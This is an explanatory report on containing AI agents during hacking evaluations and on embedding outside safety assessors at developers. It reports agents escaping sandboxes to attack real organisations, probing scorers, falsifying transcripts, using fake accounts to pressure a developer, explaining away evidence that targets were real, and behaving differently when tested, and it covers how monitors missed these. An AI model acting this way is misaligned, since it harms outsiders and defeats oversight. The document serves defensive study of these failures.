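Containing a capable agent is harder than containing ordinary software. Red teams often work with safeguards switched off, and those safeguards can greatly reduce attacks by the model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models attack infrastructure during a hacking exercise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

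The tests are also too long for anyone to watch throughout. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an exercise in which GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to take over a simulated company network. Teams repeat such exercises hundreds or thousands of times, so even a rare accident will probably happen eventually.

### How models reached real systems in 2026

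Several tests harmed or endangered outsiders in 2026, for different reasons:

| Test | Why models could reach the internet | How long until the testers noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal hacking evaluation | Supporting software had flaws that nobody knew about | About eight days after agents entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Irregular's exercises for several developers | Someone had configured the isolation wrongly | At least six months in one case |
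| An evaluation by AISI | AISI had deliberately allowed it | Three days after the evaluation began |

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. After an outage on 4 July, the security team repaired the affected service, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. The managers leading the response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

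Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Staff had investigated one alert and let the run continue, so more alerts would not have solved the failure to act.

OpenAI had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This test probably makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident.

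The tasks were also a problem because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some were impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, so the attack did not improve their scores.

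### Irregular's misconfigured tests

Irregular ran hacking exercises on computers it had meant to cut off from the internet but hadn't. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. He said the repair was straightforward and took less than a day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw.

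Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. In four of these runs, the model attacked a company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. In another, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

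The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer reading, which found no other incidents as serious as these four.

The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already criticised Anthropic because an incident in April went undetected for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six bad ones (1 − 0.99⁶). Even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

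Anthropic has also changed its mind about the causes. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had told Claude it had no internet access. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, kept attacking when researchers edited its transcript to make the danger clearer, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. Anthropic still believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents. I think both explanations are right, and a company that accepts only one of them will leave the other cause unaddressed.

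### Internet access that the testers had allowed

AISI wanted its July evaluation to resemble a real attack, so it let agents download tools from the live internet. OpenAI (2026) explains that AISI's instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some they could not. The instructions did not cover how the agents could use the internet.

AISI counted 19 events outside the intended scope, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving its code. AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. Checking the isolation in advance wouldn't have prevented this, because the connection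 was planned. The agents needed clearer limits, and AISI needed to notice sooner when they exceeded them.

### What the environment needs

One person should own the test infrastructure and have the power to refuse or stop any run. At OpenAI, the people who saw the first signs in May and those who handled the July outage had different information, and a single owner would receive both sets. The owner should not be someone who is waiting for the test results, and needs a deputy who can act at night.

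The owner is also responsible for environments that outside firms supply. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. To avoid such a misunderstanding, the company and the firm should state in writing whether the test has internet access, and each should then check that the environment matches.

**Checking isolation before each run.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for partners who test the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment can connect only to the model, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation. The partner also asks the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model gets out, it has to stop and report the escape.

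A simple connection check would probably have caught Irregular's mistake, but it might not have caught the unknown flaws at OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox beforehand. OpenAI is therefore adding separate barriers around the sandbox and the wider computer cluster, so that one failure doesn't open a route to the internet.

The test's author should also confirm that each task has a solution, and tell the model which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access", since the second can turn out to be false. For fictional websites, the author can use addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register.

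**Live monitoring.** Someone has to be able to stop a run without first proving that it is dangerous. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind one of its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an agent might still keep running for up to an hour after detection. Anthropic's new monitor is faster because it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person.

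The owner should monitor network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. AISI noticed its own problem by monitoring network traffic.

Restarting evaluations also needs approval. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, staff had repaired the service, but the managers responsible did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. The owner should require an explanation of the agents' behaviour as well as a repair.

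An eight-hour time limit on each run would have ended most of GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on the simulated network long before they finished. Instead, the company could pause each run every eight hours while someone reads a summary of the log. A 42.6-hour run would have five reviews, which would add about 4% to its length if each took 20 minutes.

The company should also limit how many runs start together. Suppose it plans 1,000 runs, and a fault in the environment causes a problem in 5% of them. If it starts with 20 and reads every transcript, it has a 64% chance of seeing the problem (1 − 0.95²⁰) before it launches the other 980. It needs live monitoring to catch rarer faults. The company should set a token budget for the whole batch and keep payment details and real passwords out of the sandbox. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number while trying to publish its package.

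Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. AISI found its problem on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. A contract could require notice within 24 hours to anyone harmed, even if the investigation has barely begun.

The contract should also cover faults that a testing firm discovers while working for another customer. According to a commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, the firm should have to notify every customer whose tests used the faulty configuration. The notice would list the affected runs, the control that failed, any activity outside the test environment and any evidence not yet checked. Customers could also ask the firm to trace their past runs. These terms would help when a fault affects several clients, as it did at Irregular, though a small company may struggle to get them.

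### A record for every run

Tracing past runs is easy only if someone wrote down how each one was set up. For one test of the coding assistant in week 20, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Run and time | Number 417, Tuesday, 09:10 to 15:40 |
| Model | Exact checkpoint number; refusal training on, filters off |
| Environment | Sandbox version 12, not shared with other runs |
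| Network | No internet access; check passed at 08:55 |
| Permitted targets | Three fake inboxes and one fake outside server |
| Limits | Review after 8 hours; 60 million tokens |
| Approval | Infrastructure owner's name, Monday, 16:30 |
| Evidence | Location of the transcript and network log, kept for two years |

Most of these items come from SC Media's proposal. If staff learn that version 12 was faulty, these records let them list, within minutes, every run that used it. Anthropic instead had to search transcripts for signs of internet access, and its first search missed a whole set.

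The network entry should record what the check found rather than copy the intended settings, which would have shown "no internet" for Irregular's tests as well.

A separate system outside the sandbox should save the transcript and the network log as the run proceeds, so that the model cannot alter them. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, though only on a small scale.

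### What the companies halted

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It resumed internal ones soon afterwards, and external ones by 31 August under the new rules for partners. It also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major developer to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI.

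OpenAI blocked the hacking evaluation entirely. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack. It then required each type of work to meet new restrictions before restarting.

There is some evidence that flawed training tasks contribute to this behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to leave its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training. The experiment doesn't establish what caused the summer's incidents, but it suggests that repairing training tasks is worth a pause.

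Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This effort started in April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of the August response. The effort strengthened Anthropic's own systems, but the company acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The move did not help with the evaluation environment because none of the engineers was responsible for it.

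Some testers found breaches, but METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

Testing with reduced safeguards was continuing in December 2026. That month, AISI reported on tests in a simulated company network, again using models without their usual protections. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position inside the network than AISI intended, though there is no report of harm outside it. It is unclear whether Anthropic has reopened all the training environments it paused.

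Some testers may have learned little from the events of the summer. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand Russian account of a BleepingComputer report, describes an October experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and about 40 of them probed the real website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch could not confirm which model was involved.

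### Does containment make tests worse?

A sealed sandbox differs from the conditions a model will work in. Real attackers download tools and look things up, so a model that can't do either may appear less capable than it is. Lahav and AISI both argue that controlled internet access may be the best way to test some hacking abilities.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which makes it hard to predict what they would do in a real system. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested. Sealing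 the sandbox more tightly won't resolve this question, and it could become harder to resolve if the sandbox is obviously artificial.

Containment also takes time, as the delays to OpenAI's research showed. However, Anthropic's external cyber evaluations stopped for up to five and a half weeks, about a fifth of the 26-week schedule. Checking the connection before each run takes little time by comparison. More expensive protections, such as separate layers of isolation, are harder to judge because nobody has published what they cost or how many incidents they prevent.

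Even good isolation may fail against more capable models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. This is a reason to improve the models' behaviour as well, and to run fewer tests at once when a new model is much better at hacking than the last.

The red team can answer most questions about the coding assistant without internet access. To test whether a hidden instruction makes the assistant send files to a stranger, the team can put the inbox and the stranger's server inside the sandbox. It can also copy in any software the assistant would normally download.

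A test of whether the assistant behaves well while browsing overnight may need the live web. If so, the team should explain in the run record why a copy won't do. Before the test starts, the team should also show that its monitor can stop an agent that leaves the permitted sites. The team might begin with five supervised daytime runs on a short list of websites whose owners have agreed to take part.

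## Bringing outside assessors into development

The two outsiders who attack the coding assistant in week 22 see the product and the sandbox but not the training data, and they aren't present when managers decide what to do about their findings. An embedded assessor, who works inside the developer for weeks or months, may see both the data and how those decisions are made. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to several such arrangements in 2026, on very different terms.

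### What outsiders add to an internal team

An internal red teamer who delays a launch has to keep working with the people who wanted to launch, while an outsider does not. Outsiders are also less likely to share the company's assumptions about its product. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for using outside assessors.

Outsiders can also bring methods that staff haven't tried. A METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both visits revealed previously unknown vulnerabilities. An employee from another department might have found as many in the same time, but nobody has made that comparison.

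Even a good internal team can do little for public trust, because its company can't publish evidence that would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company instead lets outsiders examine confidential material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic, et l'entreprise ne pourra pas les faire taire* reports that Anthropic compares these assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike banks, which don't choose their examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors.

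### What an interface can't show

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model would secretly work against its developer, which Apollo Research calls subversion. Apollo will investigate this at OpenAI by checking four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes. Each requires different evidence:

| Claim | What an assessor needs to check it |
| --- | --- |
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | Training data, reward rules and records of engineers' interventions |
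| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion | The model, good tools and time |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of the company's own use and the behaviour its monitors flagged |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The model's raw reasoning and the monitoring systems |

An assessor who can only send the model questions can check the second claim, but may not know whether the model detected that it was being tested.

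METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed four companies rather than a single model, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of the companies' release schedules. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

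The second conclusion depends on how well the companies watch their agents, which nobody can learn by questioning a model. METR says its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR is judging its own method, but the reasoning seems sound.

Working inside a company has drawbacks too. An assessor who sits beside the engineers for months may start to think like them, as some red teamers do. The host also knows what the assessor is investigating and could fix or hide problems beforehand. A developer that can afford it should therefore keep inviting outsiders who know nothing about the design, even when it has an embedded assessor.

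### The arrangements of 2026

The table uses "unclear" where the public accounts leave a term open.

| Assessor and developer | Length and staff | Access | Who pays | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic, early 2026 | 3 weeks, 1 person | Some internal monitoring and security systems | METR | METR published a summary; for the later *Frontier Risk Report*, companies approved any non-public information |
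| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | 3 weeks, 1 person each | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | METR for its own part; Redwood unclear | Broad summary only, with redactions by OpenAI |
| Accenture at Anthropic, announced 18 September | Funding planned for 5 years; staff unclear | Employee-like access is the aim, but more limited at first | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | More limited than METR's |
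| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Length unclear, 6 people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | METR | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, autumn | Length and staff unclear | Enough to review one chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed 16 November | 4 months, 6 people | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and approved staff | Unclear | Two reports, with redactions by OpenAI |
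| METR at OpenAI, agreed 16 November | Unclear | Samples from one large training run | METR | Can publish after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed 16 November | 6 weeks; staff unclear | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Unclear | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed 16 November | Unclear | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

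The visits have become longer. If Apollo's six people work full time, their four months come to about 100 person-weeks, compared with six person-weeks for the METR and Redwood pilot.

METR takes part in four of the nine arrangements. This makes it easier to compare the two companies, but if METR's methods have a blind spot, both companies will share it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports a related concern from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who welcomed embedded assessors but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

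### The right to publish

In the spring, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The summer pilot at OpenAI had stricter disclosure terms. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers of such a summary can't tell how much the company removed or how important it was. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

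By October, there was a serious dispute over what outside assessors could publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its new terms the next day. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

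METR's six employees at Anthropic have office space and company computers, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries architecture details could leak because the assessors may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

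That exception could matter a lot. In the spring, METR trusted the models' written reasoning partly because of what the companies had told it about the models' architecture. If a developer didn't tell its assessors that a model could reason at length without writing anything down, they might trust the model's written reasoning too much.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of terms for outside assessors, and not every assessor gets the terms METR has. Assessors in the first tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Those in the third also get access similar to an employee's. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio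 more access and freedom after the review.

First-tier reviews can still help engineers, but they are weak public evidence. Suppose a company commissions four of them, two find serious problems, and the company approves only the other two for publication. The public then sees only favourable reviews. At a minimum, the company should announce each review when it starts, so that people notice if the results never appear.

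### Money and independence

On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on what makes an assessor "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wanted assessors that frontier AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose payment does not depend on their findings.

Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting company Accenture the same day. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead work that includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, far more than the funding of METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months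 to August 2026.

Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its assessments. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so readers of its reports should know how much of that work involves Claude. Anthropic will also fund Accenture's assessment work directly, though it thinks money for such work should eventually come from a common pool or governments.

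METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The concern about Goodfire is its relationship with OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but Mowshowitz thinks its work at OpenAI looks a lot like ordinary contract work.

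No assessor is likely to satisfy everyone, because people with the necessary skills mostly know one another and have often worked for the same few organisations. A developer can at least publish who pays the assessor, how much, and what other work the assessor does for the developer.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

Each of OpenAI's four agreements covers a fairly narrow question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

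METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. The two organisations also planned to test OpenAI's monitors but had not settled the scope of that test.

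Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough and broad enough. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results influence release decisions. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct unwanted behaviour.

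Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because of technical difficulties. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data simply because it was unfavourable, and the same principle applies to redactions from Apollo's reports.

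The terms for conversations with staff are more complicated. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo over coffee that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in September. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for proof, such as the monitor's logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm the statement formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from unverified claims and gives OpenAI a reason to answer. But if the logs are outside the agreed scope, OpenAI can keep the fact itself out of the report by declining to confirm it.

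### The dispute over employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. When OpenAI announced its four agreements two months later, several critics said it had not kept this promise.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also complained that none of them could read Slack, the staff messaging system, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR story. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

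Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and keeps its commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded assessor. But he is glad the work is happening and calls the four organisations good choices. Nathan Calvin, another critic, thinks the agreements are a reasonable first step.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent assessment. The agreements may well support those commitments, but Altman's promise went further than the accord.

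The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Few employees at a software company need permission to talk to most of their colleagues, and Anthropic's October terms with METR show that a competitor could offer much more. But narrow access may be enough for some questions, since METR can learn a great deal about one training run from its checkpoints and records without reading anyone's messages.

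The list of approved contacts is a bigger obstacle to finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. Suppose 200 people work on a model, two of them know that a monitor was off for two weeks, and the company picks 30 approved contacts at random. There is a 72% chance that the list includes neither of the two (170/200 × 169/199). That chance would be lower if the company included the engineers who run the monitors, and higher if it left out known critics. Access to internal messages would give the assessor another way to learn about the problem.

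### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Mowshowitz describes the apparent reason as inappropriate sharing of information during work with outside safety organisations, and leaves open whether this justified the dismissals. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling this information, since a careless message to an assessor could reveal how to get around its safeguards or what it is building next.

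Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny doing anything wrong. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during that investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported the work.

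Wang says she had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to The Information, a technology news outlet, for an article about new model architectures whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

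An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right, because the letter comes from people defending their conduct and Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's case only briefly. If OpenAI is right, three experienced employees misjudged or ignored a boundary, and if the researchers are right, the boundary moved after they had acted. Clear written rules would have helped in either case, at least with the disputes over outside work.

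The dismissals may also affect assessors who had nothing to do with them, because an engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders has good reason to say as little as possible, even to an approved assessor. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

A company's rules might divide information into three groups:

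| Information | What staff may do |
| --- | --- |
| Test results, known failures, incidents, safeguard design and anything else within the agreed scope | Tell the assessor without asking anyone |
| Model architecture, future products and information about other companies | Ask a named person, who has to answer within one working day |
| Customer data and legal advice | Don't share it |

The rules should also be dated, specify which assessors they cover, and include a promise that nobody will be punished for following the version in force at the time. Anything they don't mention should be shareable, as is broadly the case with Anthropic and METR. If the default is silence, an engineer who isn't sure what she can share risks her job only by speaking.

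### Terms to settle before an assessor arrives

Suppose two assessors join the coding assistant's developer in week 9 of the 26-week schedule. They finish testing in week 21, deliver a draft in week 22 and present the final report in week 24, when managers can still delay the launch. The company and the assessors should agree in writing on the following before week 9.

1. **Scope.** They write the main questions as claims that could turn out to be false, as Apollo did. One might be "the assistant has never used a password its task didn't require". The assessors spend perhaps a quarter of their time on whatever they choose, and can ask for an extension. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack planned two days at OpenAI and had to return twice.

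2. **Named contacts.** The company names a coordinator and an engineer for each system, so that the assessors know whom to ask. The list should help them find people without limiting whom they can approach. They can hold private interviews, and managers don't learn who said what.

3. **Compute.** OpenAI promised Apollo and Transluce the compute needed for independent testing, which is hard to enforce without a number. If the coding assistant's assessors want to look for failures that occur once in 1,000 attempts, in two risk areas at three checkpoints, they need about 18,000 attempts. At 50,000 tokens each, that is 900 million tokens, or 180 chip-hours on the chips in the earlier example. The agreement should reserve those hours on particular dates, with a margin for attempts that resemble each other.

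4. **Devices.** In the summer pilot, both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI computers that never left the building. Companies have some reason for caution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Company computers limit what such a break-in can expose. But the company should install the assessors' own tools before they arrive, and an escort should stay outside during interviews.

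5. **Redaction.** The parties list the categories that the company may remove, such as working attack methods and customers' names. The company has five working days to mark passages in the draft and give a category for each. The assessors can publish the number of redactions and say whether any of them changes how a reader should understand the conclusions.

6. **Conflicts of interest.** The fee doesn't depend on the findings, and the assessors declare any shares, other contracts and recent jobs. They should also declare job offers. People move between these organisations quite often. Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI. A rule that neither assessor may work for the developer for a year after the report would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it might also put off good candidates.

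7. **Separation from the assessor's other clients.** METR's team inside Anthropic doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. For two people from a small organisation this may be impractical, in which case the company can ask them not to work for a direct competitor at the same time.

8. **What the assessors could not check.** Their report lists the claims they took on trust and the evidence they didn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) does this fairly well. It tries to mark where its conclusions rely on non-public evidence, and states that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

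9. **A return visit.** OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their summary. The coding assistant's assessors should therefore keep a few days in week 25 to attack the repaired version. If the company can't give them access then, their report should describe the flaws as "reported fixed" rather than "fixed".

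## Checking whether the support is adequate

If the red team reports no serious flaws in the coding assistant, a director should ask whether the team had the means to find any. The most specific official standard for judging this is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what developers of the most advanced models should give the people who evaluate them.

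### What the EU code asks for

The requirements are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter and apply to internal teams and outside evaluators alike:

| Resource | What the Code asks for |
| --- | --- |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, for example "at least 20 business days" for most risks and methods |
| Model access | The version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and where appropriate the model's written reasoning, raw outputs, activations and gradients |
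| Information | The model's specification and system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results |
| Compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and reruns |
| Engineering | A budget and support, partly to find bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is |
| Staff | Adequate numbers, with both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD or three years of relevant work |

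Apart from qualifications, the only number the Code gives for resources is 20 days, which is an example, not a minimum. A developer that allows 12 days has not necessarily broken the Code, but it should be able to explain why 12 were enough.

Under the Code, a company's management bodies oversee whether the people responsible for these risks get appropriate staff, money, information and compute. One way to meet the rules on responsibility is to have an executive who supports and monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development. The case for an executive sponsor from outside the product team is similar. The signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

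The most useful clause for checking the support requires a developer to write a Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report must describe the access and resources the developer's internal evaluation team received. It also explains how the company decided to proceed and includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The European AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, normally receives the report without redactions. The public gets a summary at most, but a director can ask for the whole report. METR (2025) published a template safety framework for companies unsure what to write, with sections on qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources.

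The Code is much weaker on testing during development. It calls for lighter tests at suitable points, such as when training reaches a set amount of compute, but these don't have to meet the resource requirements in the table. Those requirements apply to a full assessment, which a developer must carry out at least before putting a model on the market, and again if something seriously undermines its earlier reasoning. In the 26-week schedule, the company could therefore run small automated tests in weeks 10, 15 and 20 and test thoroughly only at the release candidate. Under the Code, a developer should also use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, which gives a red team some grounds to argue for a proper test before staff start using it.

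The chapter also covers only "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It mostly doesn't apply to the work of a red team that finds the assistant leaking customers' addresses.

### Signatories and enforcement

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro. The list included no Chinese developers of leading models, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

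Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign have to demonstrate it by other means. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

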